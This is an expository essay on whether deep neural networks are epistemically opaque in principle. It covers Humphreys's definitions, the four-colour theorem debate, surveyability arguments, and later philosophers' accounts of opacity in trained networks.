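# Epistemic Opacity and Deep Learning: Are Neural Networks Unknowable in Principle?

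## What epistemic opacity means and where the idea came from

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque if the people who rely on it do not fully know how it works. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher at the University of Virginia, introduced the idea to the field in 2004 in a book on computer simulation. Other philosophers extended it to neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, mostly from 2019 on. Anyone with a trained network's file can read every number in it and, with enough computing power, repeat every operation it carries out. Yet the engineers who built the network usually cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Philosophers disagree about whether this ignorance is permanent, partly because they use the word "impossible" in several senses.

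### Networks and simulations

A neural network is a large formula made of many small, similar ones. Each small formula, or unit, takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1, a constant of 0, and a function f that replaces negative sums with zero, then inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, until the last layer produces an output such as a label for a picture. When people use the finished network, its weights stay fixed and the activations change with every input. A large language model is a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. It can have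 many billions of weights, but each step of its computation is still elementary arithmetic.

No programmer chooses the weights. Training starts from random ones and from a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted outputs on a set of examples. For each weight w, a computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

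w ← w − η · ∂Loss/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The procedure is called gradient descent, and training repeats it until the loss is low enough. Engineers understand the update rule completely, and they choose the data, the layout of the network and the loss. Training produces a list of weights that work, but no explanation of how they work.

Humphreys's original case, the computer simulation, differs on exactly this point. On the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), last revised in 2026, a simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, uses a swinging pendulum as his example. Its angle θ obeys the equation

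d²θ/dt² + (g/ℓ) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ the pendulum's length. For large swings no solution in elementary functions exists, so a program cuts time into short intervals and computes each state from the one before. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the simplified equation has a solution that fits on one line: θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/ℓ) t). San Pedro counts the numerical route as opaque and the one-line route as transparent, because a person can follow the whole derivation.

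In both cases, somebody wrote down the equation and knew what it was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists mostly use simulations where established theory supplies the model. They often turn to machine learning where they do not know the causal relationships. Someone using a simulation therefore starts with a rule and loses track of its consequences, but someone using a neural network may never have had the rule.

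### Humphreys's definitions

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computational methods with scientific instruments: instruments extend human access to the empirical world, and computers extend the human ability to model it mathematically. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) returns to the sentence in which Humphreys described a drawback of these methods. The relation between the initial and final states of many simulations is opaque, Humphreys wrote, because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification".

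People had lost sight of the steps between input and output long before computers. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser finds this idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people whose work supplies an ordinary labourer's comforts "exceeds all computation". In 1832, Charles Babbage described a contrasting case, in which teams of human computers in revolutionary France had produced giant mathematical tables. Each person needed to understand only one step, but the mathematician at the top could in principle check them all. Schliesser suggests that Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement, and that this helps to explain why opacity was not a central topic in computing from the start.

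Humphreys sharpened the idea in a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. His 2004 book had used a single term. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, separated a weaker notion from a stronger one:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a cognitive agent X at a time t if and only if the process has epistemically relevant elements that X does not know at t.
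- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Much of the later dispute turns on single words in these two sentences.

Epistemic opacity is a property of a *process*. San Pedro concludes from this that an algorithm, an equation or a theorem is never opaque in itself, and that only carrying it out can be. Humphreys likewise denied that code in a file is a simulation before it runs. In a neural network, the things that could be opaque are therefore the computation that leads from one input to its output and the training run that turned random weights into useful ones, not the file of weights. Someone could understand either of these processes without understanding the other.

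Opacity is also relative to an *agent* and a *time*. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, imagine a person who knows the circuits of a processor and writes, in machine code, a program that prints "hello world". She can justify every step, so the program's execution is not opaque to her, but it is opaque to most people and may have been opaque to her a year earlier. Opacity in this weak sense is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions bookbinding as a process that is opaque to some people in this way. Philosophers often call simulations opaque without naming an agent, which Beisbart proposes to read as "opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability".

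The word *all* makes the definition strict, because a single unknown element makes a process opaque. A network is therefore still opaque to a researcher who has explained nine tenths of it. Humphreys remarked that readers could construct definitions of partial and full opacity for themselves. San Pedro goes further, arguing that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can reduce it even where they cannot remove it.

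Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase *epistemically relevant elements*. Humphreys said that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and gave the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. Beisbart argues that this vagueness creates a dilemma. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the complete state it computes for each moment, they clearly matter, but they are few, and a scientist can learn their outcomes from the output. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, the simulation has not been shown to be opaque under Humphreys's definition. Beisbart finds the word *know* just as vague, since a person might know that an element exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct. Durán and Formanek repair the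 definition by equating the relevant elements with the steps of a justification. This ties opacity to surveyability, which a proof has when people can check every step of it.

For networks, the dilemma is partly factual. A single multiplication inside a large network is trivial, and there are far too many of them for anyone to know. Research could find out whether the network also has larger working parts that are few enough to learn and important enough to count. Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. A complete record of a network's activations has the same problem, which is why full access to the numbers settles so little.

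The definition of essential opacity drops the reference to time and depends on what is *impossible* given the *nature of the agent*. In San Pedro's account, weak opacity depends on an agent's state of knowledge, which study can improve, whereas essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities, which he assumes are fixed. He concludes that essential opacity is a special case of weak opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, calls it a different kind of opacity. The two descriptions are compatible, because whatever is essentially opaque to an agent is opaque to that agent at every time, as San Pedro's logic requires. Alvarado distinguishes essential opacity by its cause. It results from the agent's nature, so it applies to every agent of the same nature.

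Humphreys had no doubt that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. He wrote that the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

### The anthropocentric predicament

Opacity was one part of a broader argument about science. Humphreys observed that philosophers from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn had, with few exceptions, studied knowledge as something that humans acquire, hold and use. He argued that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", because a growing number of fields now have better epistemic authorities than people. This creates what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. Durán and Formanek use the term slightly differently,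 for the claim that humans are no longer at the centre of knowledge production.

The predicament arises only while people still take part in science. Humphreys distinguished a fully automated science, where a philosopher could ignore human cognitive abilities, from a hybrid one, where machines do some of the work and humans do the rest. He expected science to remain hybrid in the near term. In hybrid science, he argued, scientists have to build representations that suit both the machine and the human reader, whereas older theories had to suit only the human reader. The weights of a neural network are a more extreme case than anything in his paper, because gradient descent selects them for low loss and ordinary loss functions do not measure readability.

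*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) extends the problem to language models. Neither users nor engineers can currently survey in real time the steps that lead to a model's output, Schliesser observes, and it is not obvious that they can always do so afterwards. But Schliesser expressly sets aside how far this opacity comes from physical reality and how far from a judgement that looking would cost too much. Applying the definition of essential opacity requires separating these two causes.

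### Three readings of "impossible"

The phrase "in principle" is ambiguous, and Humphreys himself distrusted it. He headed one part of his 2009 paper "In practice, not in principle", dismissed as fantasy the idea of a computer that calculates everything in no time, and pointed out that a weather simulation that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction. Durán and Formanek accordingly place essential opacity on the practical side of his distinction, because it depends on what human beings can do and the knowledge is logically possible. San Pedro works from the same definition but says that nobody can in principle eliminate the opacity of simulations to humans. Humphreys might have settled the matter in one sentence, but it is garbled: "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle". Durán and Formanek suspect that one "in principle" should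 have been "in practice".

"Impossible to know" can be read in three ways, and "in principle" does not distinguish between them. The labels used here to tell them apart do not come from Humphreys or his commentators.

On the *logical reading*, knowing all the relevant elements would involve a contradiction. A coherent description of an agent who knows them would refute this claim, however long the agent would have to live. Durán and Formanek see no contradiction in such an agent, and it is hard to see how one could arise for a finite computation, since a being with enough time and memory could go through the operations one by one. If this reading can be defended, the relevant elements must include something other than the operations, such as general facts about a network's behaviour that no procedure could establish.

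The *human-limits reading* takes "impossible" to mean beyond any human's finite time, memory and attention. Durán and Formanek settle on something close to this. They reject metaphysical impossibility because it would need an agreed account of the agent's essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and physical impossibility because it would depend on which physical theory one adopts. On the human-limits reading, an account of all of a network's relevant elements that a person can learn and check would refute the claim that the network is opaque. How likely such an account is depends on the size of the elements. If every multiplication counts as an element, nobody will produce one for a large network. It also depends on whether the agent may use tools. Nobody can see an atom with the naked eye, but microscopes produce images of atoms. Similarly, a person with a computer may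 be able to know things about a network that they could not know with pencil and paper.

On the *present-means reading*, a claim of opacity means that the knowledge is out of reach with the methods and resources available when the claim is made. Showing that somebody could already obtain the knowledge with existing tools would refute the claim. A method invented ten years later would end the opacity, but it would not show that the original claim was false. Julian Newman's view of simulations fits this reading. According to Durán and Formanek, he holds that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that a well-planned modular structure avoids it. They reply that good engineering produces its own opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one level of a system from people who work on another.

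Humphreys conceded that the opacity of the relation between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found analytic solutions to equations that now need simulation. This fits the present-means reading better than his own word "essential", because the mathematics would have changed while human nature stayed the same. A defender of essential opacity can answer that the new solution replaces the opaque process with a different one and leaves the original as opaque as before. San Pedro considers much the same objection to his pendulum example, that the small-swing formula is arguably no longer a computer simulation.

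The three claims are nested. If knowing the elements involved a contradiction, no human could know them, and if no human ever could, nobody can today. A full account of a network, produced with present tools, would therefore refute all three claims about that network. Failure to produce one, however many people have tried, supports only the claim about present means.

Mechanistic interpretability is the research that bears most directly on these claims. Researchers in this field try to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce its behaviour. Their main units of analysis are features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents in its internal activity, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable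 computation.

Suppose researchers had found every feature and circuit in a network and shown that together they produce its outputs. Anyone who counts each multiplication as a relevant element would still have to call the network opaque, but someone who counts only the parts needed to explain the outputs could say that nothing relevant was left unknown, provided a person can take in the list of those parts.

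## The argument that no one can check every step

A common reason for calling computer simulations opaque is that they are too long to check. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whom San Pedro quotes, wrote that no human can examine and justify every step "because the steps are too numerous". As a case for essential opacity, the argument runs as follows:

1. To be justified in accepting the result of a computation, a person must be able to check every step that leads to it.
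2. A long computation has more steps than any human can check.
3. Therefore a long computation is essentially opaque to humans.

The conclusion follows only if the epistemically relevant elements of a computation are the steps of its justification, and if knowing those steps means being able to check them. The first premise comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. The second seems to be a matter of counting the steps.

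### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, after the question had been open for 124 years. They acknowledged that their use of computers was unprecedented, and that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

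*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) describes how the proof of the four-colour theorem works. The proof assumes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. That map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. For each arrangement on the list, the proof shows that a map containing it cannot be the smallest, which contradicts the assumption. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought that four arrangements would be enough, but Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, which only a computer could work through in practice.

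In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the nature of mathematics. Mathematicians find traditional proofs convincing, can check every step, and can write them out in a formal language. But nobody could check every step of this proof, because the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime to verify. Mathematicians who accept it therefore rely on the machine, and their confidence in the machine rests on empirical facts, as confidence in a laboratory instrument does. Tymoczko concluded that the proof contains an experiment and that the theorem was the first mathematicians knew from experience.

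Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. Teller argued that a good mathematician's complicated proof would not become a new kind of proof because he could not follow it, and that the same was true of a computer's proof that no mathematician could follow. This reply defends the concept of proof but does not remove the opacity, which concerns what people can know about a process. Beisbart reports a more direct objection from Teller, that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, using a computer. Whether this counts as a person checking every step depends on whether the person may use tools.

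Checking by hand also has problems. Appel recalled a talk at Berkeley where listeners over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct. The younger listeners' doubt is a problem for the first premise, because a person who checks thousands of steps will make mistakes, and someone would then have to check that person's work. Secco and Pereira note that the philosopher Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's.

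Ordinary proofs may not meet the first premise either. *Epistemic Value of Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) reviews philosophers who deny that informal proofs merely abbreviate formal ones. Computer proofs have also grown. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) discusses one that fills 200 terabytes, which would take a person about six million years to read at one byte a second. Paulson thinks mathematicians have to be pragmatic and accept machines as an amplification of human reasoning. He denies that this makes mathematics empirical, because extensive calculations also support the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, and nobody accepts those as a proof.

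### Access and surveyability

Durán and Formanek extended surveyability from proofs to computations in general. They distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps. She may have no access to them, because the machine produces and discards them too fast or because her memory is too small. Or she may have access to all of them but be unable to check each one against the rules. They define a process as opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Read literally, this definition requires both failures, but their discussion suggests that either is enough. The difference matters for neural networks because engineers can store every activation that a network computes, which gives them access to the steps, but they can't check them all.

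Durán and Formanek compare this with a problem in the foundations of mathematics. Nobody can check every natural number, but mathematicians prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction. In the early twentieth century, they had to ask what justified those methods. The comparison also suggests a way around the argument, because induction proves infinitely many cases without checking each one.

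Their treatment of hardware has a similar consequence. They say that someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may take its result as justified without going through its internal steps. The number of steps left to check therefore depends on what the person already knows, and one general result about a type of component can remove millions of them. Durán and Formanek themselves reject the first premise. They argue that evidence that a process is reliable can justify its results, a view they call computational reliabilism.

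### Two ways of counting

Take a language model with 7 billion weights. To predict one token, which is a word or part of a word, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. This makes about 14 billion operations, if one ignores some smaller costs. A person who checked one operation a second without sleeping would need

14,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 ≈ 444 years

for a single token, and about 222,000 years for a reply of 500 tokens.

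The second premise is clearly true of one person. Whether it is true of a group depends on the length of the text. If the work were divided into small parts, as in Babbage's account of the French tables, about 1,900 people working forty hours a week could check one token in a year. The 500-token reply would take them 500 years.

Checking every step for 444 years would show that the computer had multiplied and added correctly, which few people had doubted. A second computer could confirm it almost at once. Appel suggested the same remedy for the four-colour proof, saying that worried readers could write their own program, enter the same inputs and run a check. The 444-year figure therefore overstates how hard it is to verify the arithmetic, but that much checking might not be enough to learn why the model chose that token.

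John Symons and Jack Horner argue, as Durán and Formanek report, that nobody could test every possible path through a piece of software within a human timescale, although people can still trust its results. Each point at which a program takes one of two branches can double the number of paths, so 300 such points allow up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Similarly, a unit in a neural network that replaces negative sums with zero is either on or off for a given input, so 300 of these units have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of on and off, called activation patterns.

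For some networks that figure is far too high. Suppose that all 300 units lie in one layer and that the network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, so that every possible input is a point on a plane. A unit switches between on and off where

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

which is the equation of a straight line. The 300 lines cut the plane into regions, and all points inside a region have the same activation pattern. To count the regions, draw the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two, so the line adds at most k regions. Starting from one undivided plane, the total is at most

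1 + (1 + 2 + … + 300) = 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151

Within each region, the layer's outputs follow one linear formula, so these are the layer's linear regions. A person going through one region a second could finish in about twelve and a half hours.

The naive count is too high because it treats the units as independent. Three units have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines make at most seven regions, so at least one pattern never occurs. With 300 units on two inputs, almost none of the conceivable patterns occur. No one has to study the 45,151 regions separately, because 300 lines determine them all, and 900 numbers (two weights and a constant for each unit) determine the lines.

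The saving shrinks as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the same layer can have more than 10¹⁸ regions, and with 300 or more inputs it can have all 2³⁰⁰. Networks that process photographs have many thousands of inputs, and their layers are stacked. The number of possible patterns is a poor measure of how much there is to learn about a network, but for large networks we can't assume that the true number is small.

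### Modules and hidden details

Programmers avoid the explosion of paths by dividing a program into modules. If 300 branching points are split into 30 modules of ten, and each module can be tested on its own, there are 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 paths to test instead of 2³⁰⁰. In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) uses this practice to argue that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering. He agrees that nobody can follow every execution path from beginning to end, but thinks nobody needs to if the software is well designed.

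Newman was answering Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who hold that nobody can trace the failures of a complex climate model to particular parts of it. Their reasons are that the modules interact continually, that programmers add inelegant and badly understood fixes (kludges), and that each model inherits features from its predecessors that are hard to change. Newman regards these as symptoms of bad practice. In *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), he cites a study of a commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as those confined to one component, and were 6 to 8 times as likely to persist into the next release. The study covers only one system, and it is better evidence that defects spanning several components are hard to correct than that good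 structure makes a large program transparent. Newman makes a stronger point when he asks how people find errors, a problem that Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, also think philosophers of simulation have neglected.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides details on purpose. Ordinary abstraction leaves details out, but information hiding keeps them in the system, where the lower level still needs them. A programmer who works above that level therefore cannot relate her program to what happens physically in the machine. This reply succeeds against Newman's claim that well-designed software is not opaque, but it does not establish *essential* opacity, since the details hidden from one programmer are open to another. Durán and Formanek's own rule about half-adders allows a programmer who has once understood a module to rely on it afterwards.

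Newman's remedy is hard to apply to a trained network. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to lower a single loss, and the basic procedure does not favour parts with separate functions. The result comes close to Newman's description of a kludge as complex, badly understood and with unknown limitations. Training might still produce the kind of separable parts that software engineers design deliberately, but researchers would have to find them afterwards.

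### Checking and understanding

The number of steps in a computation depends on how one divides it. Beisbart points out that the same run of a climate model can count as one computation, a series of states, calls to functions in a programming language, or single additions. He argues that this creates a dilemma for Humphreys's definition, because coarse steps can be known and fine ones may be irrelevant. Humphreys gave some support to the second point, since he thought that leaving out details can increase understanding.

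Durán and Formanek's version avoids the dilemma because it concerns whether a person could check the whole computation by hand, and the answer does not depend on how the computation is divided. Suppose the 7-billion-weight model consists of 32 equal layers. That is a manageable number of elements, but each would take nearly 14 years to check. If the layers are divided into single operations, there are 14 billion elements that take one second each, and the total is 444 years either way.

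Beisbart thinks that this captures what Humphreys had in mind, but he finds it too narrow. He objects partly that it only restates a familiar problem, since modellers have long known that they cannot verify a simulation by hand and instead test their programs on problems with known solutions. His main objection is that someone could check every step of a simulation and still not understand it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable was above 1 at one step and above 0.8 at the step before, but she may not grasp that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

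The mathematician William Thurston had explained the four-colour controversy in much the same way. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he thought the controversy reflected a continuing desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

Beisbart therefore redefines opacity. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, who have set it up and applied it for the first time, find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why it gave that figure, because the initial state, the model's equations and evidence that the program solves them well enough together explain the outcome. To understand why, they would also have to infer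 how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would give 0.32 metres. The equations have no analytic solution, so scientists have to run the model again, which is slow. On one processor, a low-resolution version needed about four hours for each simulated month, or more than two years for four simulated centuries.

A researcher can change one word of a language model's input and see the new output within seconds, so what-if questions about particular inputs are easy to answer. But the researcher lacks the known equations with which climate scientists begin their explanation. Beisbart mentions the claim that machine learning is more opaque than simulation and leaves it to future research. On his definition, whether the claim is true may depend partly on whether quick reruns count as a person's own understanding. He also leaves open whether the agent might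 be a human and a computer together.

Beisbart's definition does not support the claim that networks are unknowable in principle. He defined opacity in terms of difficulty rather than impossibility because opacity defined as impossibility could never be overcome.

### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro, unlike Beisbart, argues for degrees of opacity within Humphreys's definitions. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or more opaque to someone today than next year, and two processes can differ in opacity for the same person. He treats essential opacity as a lower bound, set by the agent's nature, on how opaque a process can be. Scientists can use expert knowledge to replace the process with a simpler one, as when they replace the full pendulum equation with the small-swing formula.

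San Pedro considers the objection that such a replacement only moves the opacity elsewhere, because the expert knowledge behind it may itself be opaque. He grants this possibility but does not settle the question. Anyone can check the replacement in the pendulum's case, at least. The formula treats the angle θ, measured in radians, as equal to sin θ. At 10 degrees, θ is about half a per cent larger than sin θ, and at 90 degrees it is 57 per cent larger, so the range in which the simple formula works is easy to state. A simplified account of a neural network reduces opacity in this way only if researchers can say where it holds and how large its errors are.

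### What the argument shows about neural networks

The argument from length does not depend on learning, weights or layers, so it applies equally to weather forecasts, the 200-terabyte proof and programs that nobody finds mysterious. Merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list, needs up to about 29 billion comparisons for a billion numbers, twice as many operations as the language model needs for a token. No one could check them all by hand, so the run is opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition if each comparison counts as a step.

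Yet a student can learn in an hour why merge sort works. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. Merging two sorted lists always gives a sorted list, and a list of one item is already sorted, so by induction the method works for a list of any length. This proof covers every run. Someone who knows it could count its parts as the relevant steps, and then the run would not be opaque to them, provided the hardware and the code work as intended.

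On the human-limits reading, the argument shows that no person can check all of a large network's operations one by one. It doesn't establish anything on the logical reading, because the number of operations is finite. If a person may check larger units, as Durán and Formanek's half-adder rule allows, the second premise depends on whether the network has larger units that somebody could come to know, rather than on how many operations it has.

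Merge sort also has a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a correct output. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in order. Nobody can write a comparable statement of which arrangements of pixels show a dog, which is one reason engineers train networks for such tasks instead of programming them. So a sorting program and a language model can both be impossible to check by hand, even though the sorting program comes with a short explanation of why it works and the language model does not. If neural networks are opaque in a way that sorting programs are not, the source of that opacity must be something other than the length of the computation.

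## Kinds of opacity that philosophers found in neural networks

Neural networks seemed to differ from sorting programs and climate models because nobody chooses the values of their weights or gives any single weight a meaning. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) concentrates on the first difference, arguing that because training sets the weights, developers "do not wholly determine the way in which the problem is actually solved". He thinks this is why machine learning can find solutions that people would have missed, and why people struggle to explain those solutions.

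The philosopher Florian Boge made more of the missing meanings. In the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the weight's position, another for friction and another for frequency. In a trained network, people have agreed meanings only for the inputs and the outputs. Boge's example is a tiny network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. The following weights make it work:

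h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If each input is 0 or 1, then y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For instance, inputs of 1 and 1 give h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0. Boge points out that the network models the logical "exclusive or" only if somebody has decided that the inputs represent truth values. The inputs could equally represent currents in a circuit.

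A single weight means very little here. If we multiply the weights and the constant that feed h₂ by ten, and change the −2 to −0.2, every output stays the same. Listing the two units in the other order also changes nothing, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. But we can say what each unit does. h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and h₂ registers whether both are. Nobody had to assign those meanings in advance, so people may still be able to find meaning in parts of a network that were assigned none.

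### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and some systems are hard to understand even for experts who have the code. She traced this last difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure laws can address secrecy and education can address a lack of skill, but neither helps an expert who already has the code and can read it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes from Burrell's work that policy should depend on the source of the opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar distinction in 2019 between models that are too complex for anyone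 to understand and models that are closed only to people outside the company.

Burrell's argument about experts rests on the empirical premise that useful models have "a degree of unavoidable complexity". She conceded that someone can write a learning program with almost fully comprehensible logic, but thought such a program was unlikely to be of much use. Researchers can investigate how much complexity a task needs. Her claim was about machine learning in general, and one of her examples, a spam filter, was not a neural network.

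In 2017 Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys described a problem closer to Boge's, which they called *representational opacity*. A network may sort its inputs by properties that people have no concepts for, so someone who can read every activation still doesn't know what the activations stand for. A doctor told that unit 412 was very active when the network processed a scan learns nothing about the patient. A network can be opaque in this sense even if someone could eventually work out what unit 412 responds to.

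### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Humphreys defined opacity relative to an agent, and Zednik asks which agents matter. His example is a bank's system for estimating the risk of a loan. The agents include the teller who enters the data, the back-office employee who makes the decision, the applicant affected by it, the past customers whose records trained the system, the engineers who built it, and the regulators who inspect it. For Zednik, an element is epistemically relevant to an agent if the agent can cite it to explain the output or some other element. The teller needs to know what the variables for income and risk are, while the engineer needs to know what happens between them. A list of weights would help hardly any of these people, because many networks learn abstract representations that do not correspond to individual weights.

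Zednik sorts the questions using a framework from David Marr, a vision scientist who held that one can explain an information-processing system at several levels: what it does and why, how it does it, and where in the hardware this happens. The loan system can therefore be opaque at one level but not at another. A bank could answer the teller, the applicant and the regulator truthfully while its engineers still did not know how the system reached its estimates.

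In a footnote, Zednik treats Humphreys's "impossible" as practical impossibility, because it depends on an agent's limited time, money and computing power. New techniques that use these resources better are therefore "poised to reduce the scope of the impossible". He does not claim that networks are unknowable, but he allows that some systems may stay opaque even after researchers apply the most powerful techniques, and he declines to speculate about which.

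Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a paper of 2020, also draws on Marr, but she divides up what there is to know:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data.

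A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate, but found errors in the code only by comparing their results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's memory, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

According to Creel, trained networks mainly lack functional transparency. Like Beisbart's Susan, someone who traced every unit's response to a picture might still not know why the network got the picture right, or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys had expected a step-by-step decomposition to yield an explicit algorithm, but Creel argues that it often does not. She doesn't say that the algorithm must stay unknown, and she calls it premature to stop insisting on transparency where scientists cannot get rid of opacity, as Humphreys recommended in 2004.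 She is more pessimistic about tracing every step, because she thinks a sufficiently complex program is opaque in practice and "likely to remain so".

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) strengthens Creel's view, claiming that it is not possible to know which algorithm a deep network implements "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training". It is hard to see why an algorithm's origin should have this effect. If gradient descent had arrived at the weights of the "exclusive or" network, its two units would be just as easy to read. The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard makes a similar argument. Training starts from random weights, and there is a tiny chance that they exactly match the weights another network reached by training. The two networks would then be identical and equally hard to understand, although one had never processed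 any data.

### How a network learns and what it learns

Boge's paper (online 2021, print 2022) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes its function in response to data. Boge regards it as continuous with the opacity of simulations and doubts that it does much harm to scientific understanding. *What-opacity* concerns which features of the data the network has learned to rely on. He thinks simulations lack it, because the algorithm that people wrote already contains whatever makes a simulation's starting values lead to its results.

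His evidence comes largely from particle physics. In 2014, Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of program to pick out collisions that produced a particular particle. The older kinds did much better when physicists supplied them with quantities calculated from the detector's measurements, such as the mass of a decayed particle. The deep network did well with the measurements alone and gained only a little from the extra quantities. Baldi and colleagues concluded that it had found the same information by itself.

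Boge argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent because researchers can study them using separate sets of variables. To study how networks learn, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output as training went on. Their data were artificial dots on a sphere, and what the dots stood for did not matter. To study what a network had learned, Spencer Chang and colleagues used simulated collisions involving a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, which removed the information about mass, and then checked whether a network could still pick out the particle. In one version of the particle's physics it could not, and in another it could until they also removed the information about the angles at which the collision products flew apart. They did not need to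 know how the weights had changed during training.

These two studies show that there are two questions, but not that the questions are independent, and Boge accepts that many studies make progress on both at once. His more serious worry is about discovery. Chang and colleagues could remove mass because they already suspected that mass mattered. Suppose instead that a network trained without labels groups some collisions together, and the group turns out to contain a particle that no theory predicted. Physicists would have no list of candidate features to remove. Boge thinks it far from clear that they could make sense of the discovery, and he notes that Michael Faraday needed two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force. But Faraday did succeed, and Boge describes a possibly very long delay between discovery and explanation without arguing that the explanation could never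 come.

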